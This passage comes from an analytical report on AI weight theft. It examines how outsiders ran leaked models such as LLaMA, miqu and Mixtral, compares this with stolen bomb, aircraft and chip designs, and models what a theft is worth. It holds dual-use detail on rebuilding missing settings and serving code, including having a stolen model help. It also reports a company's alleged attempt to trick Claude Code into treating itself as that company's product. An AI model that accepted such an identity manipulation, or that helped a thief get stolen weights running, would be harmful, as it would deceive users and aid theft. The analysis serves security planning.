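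Outsiders had leaked copies of LLaMA running almost at once. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a 4 March post by a user who had loaded the smallest version, with seven billion weights, into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single good consumer graphics card has. Meta had already published the code for running LLaMA and a paper on its design, so the user had very little to work out.

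He was unsure about the model's first answer. LLaMA was a base model, so it did not reliably follow instructions. Within two weeks of the leak, outsiders had dealt with this problem and with the need for an expensive graphics card. Researchers at Stanford trained LLaMA on example answers written by an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which compressed the weights and ran them on ordinary laptops.

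Alpaca is weaker evidence about thieves than its timing suggests. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Stanford team held back its trained weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The team was working openly and didn't need a leaked copy. Still, it showed that a small group could give a base model basic post-training in days, using a company's stronger model as the teacher.

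The second leak took outsiders even less work to use. At the end of January 2024, a compressed language model called miqu-1-70b appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that some users suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 (quoted in Dataconomy, 2024).

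Public engines already ran Llama 2, and the leaked files were in GGUF, a format that includes the tokenizer and architecture settings, so users could test miqu before they knew what it was. A day after Mensch's post, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most of users' early tests. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

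These scores don't show how much the compression reduced the model's quality, because outsiders had no uncompressed copy to compare with. Software can convert 4-bit numbers back to 16 bits, but it can't restore what rounding removed. If compression turned 0.37 into 0.4, the converted copy also contains 0.4. People still modified the model. *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* describes a larger version with 120 layers, which its maker built by interleaving layers of a converted copy with themselves.

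### NovelAI and the test picture

In an earlier leak, the weights came from NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories. It added an image generator on 3 October 2022, and the generator's weights leaked within days. The generator was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, so users could easily run it by loading the weights into a free program made for Stable Diffusion. But they wanted to know whether it produced the same pictures as the original service.

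*NovelAI Tutorial*, an anonymous guide, tells users to check their copy with a standard prompt for a picture of Asuka Langley, an anime character, sitting on a chair. Someone posted the prompt on 8 October, five days after the generator's launch. The guide's author revised it later, so the date shows only that users had begun to compare pictures by then.

A single picture is an unusually good test of whether a copy of this kind of image model works correctly. The software starts from random noise, determined by a number called the seed, and removes it step by step. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a correct copy produces nearly the same picture as the original. A wrong setting usually produces a visibly different one. By contrast, detecting a small fault in a language model takes hundreds of answers.

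Outsiders could not work out every setting from the weights. Stable Diffusion uses a separate network, the text encoder, to turn the prompt into lists of numbers, and it normally takes them from the encoder's last layer. NovelAI wrote in a technical post that it used the second-to-last layer. Both layers produce lists of the same length, so the model runs with either, and someone with only the tensor shapes could not tell which was right. The tutorial includes the correct setting.

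Another setting, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once for the prompt and once for a list of unwanted features such as "bad hands". The software then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{-} + s\,(\varepsilon_{+} - \varepsilon_{-})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{+}$ is the estimate for the prompt, $\varepsilon_{-}$ is the estimate for the unwanted features, and $s$ is the guidance scale. *sdg FAQ*, another anonymous guide, gives a scale of 12, NovelAI's default list of unwanted features, and an offset of 31,337 for some of the random noise.

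Comparing pictures would help with some of these settings much more than with others. A user can try the last few encoder layers in minutes and adjust the guidance scale gradually. But pictures don't show whether a guess at the offset is close, because a nearly right value produces noise as different from the correct noise as any other wrong value does. Users more likely found that number in leaked code or settings than by trial. A thief with a closed language model could likewise correct the settings that have gradual effects but need the code for arbitrary ones.

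The guides don't measure how closely a copy matches the original. *sdg FAQ* calls one component of the leaked model optional because pictures are sometimes better without it. Many of its readers wanted attractive pictures and didn't need an exact copy.

### A weekend without Mixtral's code

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B deliberately on Friday 8 December 2023, but at first it just posted a link to an 87-gigabyte file "with no additional context" (Willison 2023, *Mixtral of experts*). A user soon copied the weights to Hugging Face. At that point there was no official report and the weights were the main thing available, according to Weights & Biases' *Mistral Quietly Unveils Mixtral 8x7B*.

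Mixtral was a mixture of experts, a design few people had run at home, but users understood its outline on the first day. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI bucks release trend by dropping torrent link* quotes a Reddit post that described eight experts, with each token using two. The download included a small settings file with both numbers, so users didn't have to work out by experiment how many experts each token uses, which tensor shapes don't reveal. They also had a clue to the software, because Mistral was thought to have trained the model with MegaBlocks, a public library for mixtures of experts, according to The Decoder's *Mixtral*.

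Anyone who wrote their own code still had to know how to combine the two experts' results. Mixtral converts the router's scores for the two chosen experts into shares that add up to one:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of numbers, $T$ the two experts with the highest scores, $s_i$ the score of expert $i$, and $E_i(x)$ its output. Another plausible rule calculates the shares over all eight experts and then ignores six. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and six zeros. Mixtral's rule gives the chosen experts 73% and 27%. The alternative gives them 46% and 17%, so the layer's output is only 63% as large as it should be. Both rules use the same tensors, but with only two likely options, someone could test both on a page of ordinary text and soon see which predicts it better.

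The newsletter Interconnects reported that people spent the weekend trying to work out how to evaluate the model fairly. Official code for vLLM and for Hugging Face's Transformers, another widely used program, arrived on Monday, and Mistral published its description of the model the same day. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) says the company had submitted the changes to vLLM. The three days therefore measure how long Mistral waited. Outsiders working alone might have needed more or less time to produce equally good software. No reliable measurement shows how close the weekend versions came to the official code.

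In April 2024, Mistral again released a model as a bare download, the 281-gigabyte Mixtral 8x22B. Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, calls this Mistral's "now standard operating procedure". Public engines could already run a Mistral mixture of experts by then, so outsiders had much less to work out than they did the first time.

### Gemma 3n, where outsiders got stuck

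A case from 2025 is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar architecture. That May, Google previewed Gemma 3n, a small model for phones and laptops, at its developer conference. People could run the preview in Google's software, but Google had compiled the model for that software, turning readable code into low-level operations. To run it in other software, people had to work out the design from the compiled file or wait.

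SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* summarises how a developer known as antimatter15 tried to work out the design of Gemma 3n. The developer unpacked the model file and had the AI models Claude and Gemini interpret its operations and draft equivalent code in PyTorch, a common programming library for AI. This revealed much of the design, including an extra table of embeddings for each layer, which software can keep in slower storage and read only when needed for a token. The model also replaces some large tensors with pairs of thin ones. A tensor of 2,048 by 2,048 has 4.2 million weights, while one of 2,048 by 64 and another of 64 by 2,048 have 262,144 between them, a sixteenth as many.

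The project did not produce a working model. Its author warned of possible mistakes and asked others to help complete it. In *gemma-3n-E2B-prototype-pytorch*, h4shy describes a second attempt, a converted copy that leaves out the vision components, fills some gaps with "generic values" and is unlikely to run. The copy contains 975 million weights, while Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* lists five billion for the smaller version of the model. Google released the full model on 26 June, more than a month after the preview. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) lists Transformers, llama.cpp and several other programs as supporting it that day.

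In one way, these two developers had an easier task than a thief with only a weight file, because the compiled file contained the model's calculation as well as its weights. But they were hobbyists, the model was already available to use, and they could expect a proper release. Their failure shows that a month of part-time work can be too little. A paid team would probably have finished, especially with the coding agents of 2026, which are much better than those of May 2025.

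In the case of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a settings file leaked without the weights. Days before OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025, developers noticed model pages on Hugging Face from accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. The pages soon disappeared, but the settings file had already spread. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes the settings, including 128 experts with four used for each token. Nobody could run gpt-oss with the settings alone, but they are what a thief with only a weight file lacks. Such a small file can get out through a brief mistake on a website, while copying a terabyte of weights takes far longer.

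### How the cases compare

The table leaves out gpt-oss, because only its settings leaked.

| Case | What got out | What was missing | Who filled the gap, and how fast | How close the result came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights and add-on networks | Some of the service's settings | Anonymous users; comparisons had begun within 5 days of launch | Users checked by eye |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights; the code was already public | Instruction training and software for ordinary computers | First run within a day; llama.cpp and Alpaca within two weeks | Same weights, with some loss when compressed |
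| Mixtral, December 2023 | Weights and settings | Inference code and a description | Users improvised over a weekend; Mistral supplied code after 3 days | Official code matched; earlier versions unmeasured |
| miqu, January 2024 | Compressed weights | Full-precision weights | Existing software ran it immediately | Level with Mixtral in users' tests; loss from compression unknown |
| Gemma 3n, May 2025 | Compiled model | Readable code for other engines | Two outsiders tried; Google supplied it after more than a month | The outsiders' versions did not run |

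Familiarity with the model's design seems to matter most. People could run LLaMA and miqu almost immediately because they had public code for the same design, and those using NovelAI's model had Stable Diffusion. Mixtral and Gemma 3n had less familiar designs, and in both cases the developer supplied what outsiders were missing. Five cases can't separate the effect of a new design from other differences, such as how many people were interested, but the pattern fits the fact that tensor shapes don't fully specify a design.

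The most obvious limit of these cases as evidence is the size of the models. The largest in the table has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A hobbyist could test a new setting for LLaMA on one graphics card, but a thief has to spread a model like Kimi K3 over several servers. The nine weeks that the SGLang team spent on DeepSeek-V3 are a better guide to that work.

The open communities also had an advantage that money only partly replaces. Suppose a fault is rare enough that each user has a 1% chance of noticing it in a given week. The chance that at least one of $N$ users notices is

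$$1-(1-0.01)^N$$

If each person working with a model independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault in a given week, the chance that at least one of them finds it that week is over 99.99% with 1,000 users, but 18% with 20 analysts in a secret project. The analysts would need about 15 weeks for a 95% chance. A state could shorten this by paying engineers to run systematic tests, which hobbyists often skip. But its engineers could not post a puzzling output on a public forum, or ask the developer to correct a template, without risking exposure. They could still read other people's published solutions, which would help if the stolen model resembled an open one.

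A thief also can't wait for the developer of a closed model to provide software, because the developer has no plan to release its code. Outsiders got good software for Mixtral and Gemma 3n by waiting for the developers.

A familiar design should also help with larger models, and so should having the settings along with the weights. A competent team with both, and with enough chips, could plausibly get a first sensible answer from a trillion-weight model within days or a few weeks, though matching the developer's speed and quality would take longer. If the design is new and the code is missing, the Gemma 3n case gives no reason to expect success within a month, and many person-months remains a sensible guess. In either case, it would help to have a public service to compare with, as NovelAI's users did.

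## How stolen weights compare with stolen weapon and chip designs

Most of the people who worked on leaked models were hobbyists. Thefts of weapon and chip designs go back further, and they involved governments and large companies that put skilled engineers to work on what they had stolen. The stolen designs often saved less effort than one might expect, largely because the engineers lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and haven't written down.

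Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two sociologists of technology, who define explicit knowledge as information in words or symbols, which people can copy from a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into that form. War on the Rocks quotes former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Weights fit this rule badly because much of what they hold is skill, yet they are a file that anyone with access can copy.

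### The Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. A second spy also supplied the design. The Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the American bomb.

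MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons. Their evidence, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), includes how much work the Soviet team still had to do even though it already had the design. The team needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people for the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton said his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The engineering was harder for them than the physics, and the country also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

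Britain had documents as well as more than 20 British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the bomb. In 1944, planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. It had also twice changed the design it set out to copy.

| Programme | Began | First test | Help with the design |
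|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Description and diagram from spies |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Fragments that Soviet advisers left behind |

These dates are weak evidence of how much having a design helps. France had no design to copy and took as long as Britain. Every programme also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and add that the American weapon designers they interviewed may have stressed practical experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests.

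The design may also be the easier part to get. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons, to design a credible one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper but didn't have to build the weapon.

The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen material, which would mean that spying saved it two or three of the six or seven years it would otherwise have needed. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received so laboriously, though he agrees that the material removed a lot of uncertainty.

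Holloway's figure is an expert's judgement, but it is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, because a team can repeat most of the work and still finish early if it avoids approaches that fail. Fuchs's material, along with an official American report, gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Holloway also thinks Soviet physicists could make good use of the material only because they were already so advanced.

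The information Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union was closer to what RAND calls an algorithmic insight than to a weight file. The Soviet team learned how to build a bomb but received nothing they could use straight away.

### Copying a bomber, and trying to copy a stealth fighter

The Soviet Union had actual aircraft to work from, not just diagrams, when it copied the American B-29 bomber. In 1944, three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. Soviet pilots were flying them the following year.

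Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 bomber. Tupolev's engineers took one apart and kept another intact for reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service about two years later. The Soviet Union built more than 800.

The engineers could measure every part, but Soviet factories couldn't always make it. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, such as one-sixteenth (1.5875 millimetres), while Soviet mills rolled metric sheet. Using thicker metal would add weight and using thinner metal would reduce strength, so the engineers had to recalculate many of the parts. They fitted a Soviet engine from a family that had begun with American engines built under licence. Even with working examples and an experienced industry, the copy took about two years to reach its first flight.

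Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that copying a modern aircraft is much harder than copying a battleship was a century earlier. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. The Gillis conclude that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money.

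In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, the brothers explained part of why stolen designs are not enough to build a modern weapon. The builder also needs an advanced industrial base, and the know-how is spread across a great many people. A shortage of stolen data was not the main obstacle, since China has reportedly taken more than 50 terabytes of data on American weapons, as the brothers note in The Washington Post. That is more than five times the size of a model with ten trillion weights stored at 8 bits each.

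Fighter engines show why small gaps in know-how matter so much. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a 0.1% probability of failure is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter. If that were the risk on each flight, a fleet of 300 fighters that each flew 100 times a year would have 30 engine failures a year. At the time, China still lagged in such engines and in aerospace software.

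Gilli and Gilli's conclusion may be too strong. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014) credits much of the improvement in Chinese weapons to foreign technology, some of it stolen, combined with better manufacturing at home. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew in 2011, and National Security Journal's *‘She Can Shoot Down an F-22 or F-35’* reports that more than 300 are now in service. A fleet of that size suggests that missing know-how delays a determined state but doesn't stop it forever, though it doesn't show that the J-20 equals its American rivals or how much the stolen data contributed.

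### Chip layouts and the factories that can use them

A chip layout is a file, like a model's weights. It gives the exact shapes for each layer that a factory builds on a silicon wafer. But designers draw a layout for one factory's manufacturing process, which sets limits such as how close together two wires may run. A factory with a different process would have to redraw much of the layout.

The process is the harder thing to obtain. It consists of hundreds of steps or more, each with its own temperatures, chemicals and timings. The most advanced chips also need lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes and that it may not sell to China. And a factory with the right machines and written instructions still needs experience, because a speck of dust or a slightly uneven layer can ruin a chip. A simple formula gives the yield, the share of chips that work:

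$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Here $A$ is the chip's area in square centimetres and $D$ is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres, and a wafer has room for about 60 of them. Two factories could use the same layout and get very different yields. In a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips work, or 27 per wafer. In a factory with one defect per square centimetre, the yield is 0.03%, or one good chip from about 50 wafers. Real factories do better than the formula suggests, because designers include spare circuits and sell partly damaged chips as cheaper models. Engineers reduce defects by tracing their causes one by one over many thousands of wafers. Lennart Heim had this sort of practical learning in mind when he said that blueprints were not enough.

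Stolen process knowledge can help a rival, especially when experienced people bring it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, sued the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2003, three years after SMIC's founding. TSMC said SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and used documents describing its manufacturing steps. In 2005, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million. TSMC later went back to court, and in 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused its trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares.

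SMIC still had to build its factories and buy the machines, which were then available on the open market. It was selling chips within about two years of its founding. Nobody can say how much longer that would have taken without theft, since SMIC could also have learned a lot from experienced staff who brought no documents. It never caught up with TSMC's best processes.

### A finished product that copies exactly

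Someone who steals a weapon or chip design still has to manufacture the product, while stolen weights are already the product and can be copied without a factory. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes copying them as trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A second copy costs the price of a disk. By comparison, every Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, took nearly as much metal and labour after the first as the one before it.

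Copies of a weight file are also identical, and a computer can check in minutes whether two files match to the last bit. Weapons built from the same design differ. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a weapons specialist who says that documentation has never been exact enough to ensure replication. Material batches vary, suppliers close, and new workers do things differently. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore received 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to decide whether a part with a nick or a scratch was still good enough.

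The trouble with Kimi K2 in vLLM showed that identical model files can produce different behaviour depending on how people run them. A stolen model can therefore differ from the original, much as a weapon can differ from its design because of how people built it.

Stolen weights are valuable because of the training that produced them. One American bomb designer tried to write a classified textbook of everything his colleagues knew, but gave up because he found the subject "too dynamic". Model developers also rely on judgement they may not be able to explain when they choose data or decide that a training run is going wrong. That judgement has already affected the weights, so a thief benefits from it without learning how to make such decisions.

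Sociologists call it black-boxing when a machine that people can buy takes over work that once required skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi's example is the computer, which replaced the many people who did the bomb's arithmetic by hand. A weight file black-boxes much of the work of an AI laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that if weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. But a model would still run after everyone who trained it had retired, provided someone had kept the software and suitable chips.

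Mistakes can also be less serious in a stolen model. A fighter whose engine fails may crash, but a model that gives wrong answers 5% more often than the original is still worth using. Testing is easier too. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings for experiments in 18 months, while someone with a stolen model can try a new setting in minutes. However, it is harder for the thief to tell whether the model is working properly. People have rarely disagreed about whether a nuclear test worked, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran for seven weeks with a fault that didn't show up in ordinary exams.

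### A stolen model that helps its thief

Unlike a stolen bomb or aircraft, a capable model can help its thief build the missing parts, because it can write software. The best evidence of how much software a model can write comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025.

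Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, about as many as a big inference engine. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first full version in about two days. Fixing its roughly 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours.

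The translation passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code since June 2026, and Willison (2026) reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

A thief who runs the model would pay for chips instead of tokens. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 11 per second for each of 64 agents. A model as large as Mistral Large 4 could produce that many tokens in the same 11 days on two to six rented H200 servers, for roughly $13,000 to $38,000. A larger model would cost more, but the price of computing would rarely stop a thief from porting an engine.

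Sumner had three things that a thief might lack. The agents could read the original program, which specified exactly what the new one had to do. They could run a test suite with more than a million checks. And Sumner, who had written the first version, watched the work and corrected the process when it went wrong. Early on, for example, the agents kept undoing one another's changes until he banned the commands responsible.

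Even so, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but did different things. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the developers' test version worked but the version for users had a fault. A similar mistake in an inference engine could lower a model's performance without stopping it from running.

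The Bun port is therefore a good guide to moving stolen serving code to another kind of chip, which a thief might need to do, because the original code would be available to read. However, Bun runs on ordinary processors, and its port involved no kernels for AI chips. The port is a poor guide to rebuilding an architecture from tensors alone, because the agents would have no original program or tests.

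Two papers deal with software closer to what a thief needs. *VibeTensor* (2026) presents a deep learning system that AI agents wrote, from the programming interface down to memory management on Nvidia chips. The agents checked their work by building the software and running tests. *EngineAgent* (2026) is less encouraging for a thief. Adding new models to inference engines for phones and similar devices still takes substantial human effort, and the paper argues that general coding agents such as OpenHands don't solve the problem by themselves. EngineAgent's developers propose a specialised agent, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of general ones.

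A stolen model can't help write the software needed to run it until some version of that software works. A thief could first write a simple, slow version. Once that gave sensible answers, the model could help write a fast version, and the thief could test it by comparing the two versions' answers. The comparison wouldn't catch a mistake in the slow version if the fast version repeated it. Alternatively, the thief could start with help from a free open-weight model.

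### Where the old lessons still apply

Many of the things a bomb programme needs can't be copied from a document. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists nuclear material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money and organisations that can manage a large project. A thief with stolen weights needs fewer things, but one of them is chips, which, like nuclear material, can't be copied. The thief has to buy, rent or make them, and making them runs into the yield problem described above.

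Running the model also takes skill, even when the tools are for sale. Iraq's nuclear programme is a good test of whether bought equipment can replace experience. Iraq collected the published research, had weapons-related computer programs and bought much of the specialised equipment from Western companies. The programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s but still had no bomb by 1991. Inspectors found that a lack of skilled people had held it back, though Israel's bombing of a reactor in 1981 also did serious damage.

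Free inference engines and rented servers are also ready-made tools, but far more people know how to use them. People interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had only about 50 to 70 good bomb designers in the late 1980s. By contrast, staff at every company that hosts open-weight models now practise much of what a thief would need to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how work on civilian nuclear reactors can similarly teach skills that are useful for weapons. A thief can therefore hire people who have already done most of the work elsewhere, and who would lack experience mainly with whatever is unique to the stolen model.

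A thief who wants to build the next generation of model still needs the training recipe, and the weights reveal little of it. Having the finished product may even be a disadvantage here, because the thief skips the work of training and so misses the practice that a company gets from training its own weaker model. The Soviet Union took four years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the United States had taken seven. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less in this step, and later programmes also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. But the Soviet team had gained experience by repeating the American work on the atomic bomb, and some of that must have helped.

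### Captured machines

Stolen weights are more like a captured machine than a blueprint, because they already work. Soviet pilots could fly captured B-29s within months, while engineers needed about two years to produce the first copy. Using stolen weights is more like flying the bomber than copying it. The thief needs supplies and trained people, but doesn't have to know how the developer made the model.

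Stolen weights differ most clearly from captured bombers in that a thief can copy them. A country that captures three bombers has only three, and they wear out without spare parts, but a thief can run one weight file on as many servers as there are chips for. Weights are also less complete than a captured aircraft, which has its engines and instruments on board. A closer match would be an airframe that its captors could copy for free but had to fit with their own engines.

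Tupolev's engineers, who copied the B-29 for the Soviet Union, could usually see what a pump or a hinge was for, but they couldn't always reproduce the material. Someone with stolen weights can copy every number exactly and still not know what most of them do. This makes the model easy to copy but its design hard to improve, whereas copying the B-29 taught Soviet industry methods that it could use in later aircraft.

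The theft of weights may also go unnoticed for months, or forever, because the developer still has the originals, whereas the United States knew that its bombers had not come back. If the developer keeps selling access to the model during that time, the thief would have a working original to compare with the stolen copy.

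## What the theft is worth to different attackers

The Soviet Union had no comparable bomber of its own when it copied the B-29. Someone who wants a capable language model has several alternatives to stealing one. They can download Kimi K3 for free, pay for an account with OpenAI, or train their own model on the answers of American ones. The theft is worth only what it adds to the best of these:

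$$\text{gain} = V_{\text{stolen}} - \max(V_{\text{open}},\ V_{\text{paid}},\ V_{\text{distilled}})$$

Each $V$ is the value of what the attacker can do with that model and the complements they have or can get, minus the cost of running it. The formula doesn't include what the developer spent on training. RAND's figures for training costs indicate what it would take to reproduce a model, which most attackers would never try to do. A gang that needs a thousand convincing scam emails can get them from a free model, so it gains nothing by stealing one that is also better at mathematics.

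The gain also has to justify the theft itself. In RAND's classes of attacker, which Dean (2025) uses in *Security Forecast*, a leading criminal group might spend up to $1 million on an operation and use about ten professionals. An intelligence agency's ordinary operation might cost up to $10 million and involve about 100 people. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states might take up to $1 billion and 1,000 people. These figures are limits on what each attacker could put into an operation, not estimates of what stealing a model would cost.

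### How quickly a lead wears off

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held it in turn, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days, according to Epoch AI. Some of them beat the previous leader by less than the margin of error, so the typical lead would be somewhat longer if only clear improvements counted.

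A stolen model gives the thief an advantage until a model they could have had anyway is just as good, even if another closed model overtakes it sooner. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier.

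The real lag is probably even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their strongest models, which are the ones most worth stealing, and the index leaves these out.

Suppose a thief has no better alternative than an open-weight model. The time left to benefit is

$$\text{useful months} = L - a - s$$

where $L$ is the open-weight lag, $a$ the time since the stolen model's release, and $s$ the time the thief needs to get it running well. With a lag of four months, a theft on release day and one month of work, the thief has three useful months.

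The advantage also shrinks during those months as open-weight models improve. If it shrinks at a steady rate, the thief's total benefit, compared with using the model from the day of its release, is

$$\left(\frac{L-a-s}{L}\right)^2$$

The square appears because a delay shortens the time left and also shrinks the advantage the thief starts with. The table uses an assumed lag of four months.

| When the theft happens | Time to get the model running | Useful months | Total benefit |
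|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 1 month | 3 | 56% |
| Release day | 3 months | 1 | 6% |
| Release day | 4 months or more | 0 | 0% |
| Seven weeks after release | 1 month | 1.4 | 12% |
| Four months before release | 1 month | 7 | 306% |

A thief who is delayed a month by trouble with the serving software therefore loses 44% of the benefit. If the model has an unfamiliar design and the thief has no code to run it, the many person-months of work could use up the entire benefit. A model that the developer has finished but not released is worth several times as much as one already on sale.

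The calculation treats every point on the index as equally valuable and assumes steady progress, but open-weight models improve in jumps. It also doesn't fit attackers who need a model only once.

### Distillation, the cheaper route

For an attacker that trains its own models, the main alternative to theft is distillation through the developer's public service. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

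American developers don't offer their services in China, so the companies went through cloud platforms, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of "transfer stations" that pass requests along. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. According to the agencies, Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

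The agencies conclude that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, and that it is the core of these companies' strategy. They base the second conclusion on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but scale alone is weak evidence. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.04% of the 27 trillion that Zhipu used to pre-train GLM-5. Post-training needs far less text, though, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning and tool use could meaningfully improve a model at that stage.

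Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Epoch AI dates GPT-5's release to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't undermine the general accusation, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic have reported, but it is a reason for caution about which models were used to train which.

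Distillation is cheap compared with a major intelligence operation. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens cost $250,000. The student model also uses the company's own architecture, tokenizer and serving software, and runs on the chips its engineers designed it for, so they don't have to work out an unfamiliar position encoding or chat format.

Stealing the weights still gives a thief things that distillation can't. The most important is access to models that the developer hasn't released or offers only to selected customers. The thief also gets all of the teacher model's ability without any training, and can read the private reasoning that, according to the agencies, Chinese companies have tried to extract.

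Distillers also depend on access to the developer's model, and the developer is trying to stop them. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. A thief who runs a stolen copy gets the original answers, and the developer can't cut off access.

### Five attackers compared

The table lists what each kind of attacker would bring to a stolen model. The last column refers to the four levels of use: getting the model to run, matching the developer's results, running it at scale, and adapting it or building a successor.

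| Attacker | Has or can get | Lacks | Best alternative to theft | Levels of use it can reach |
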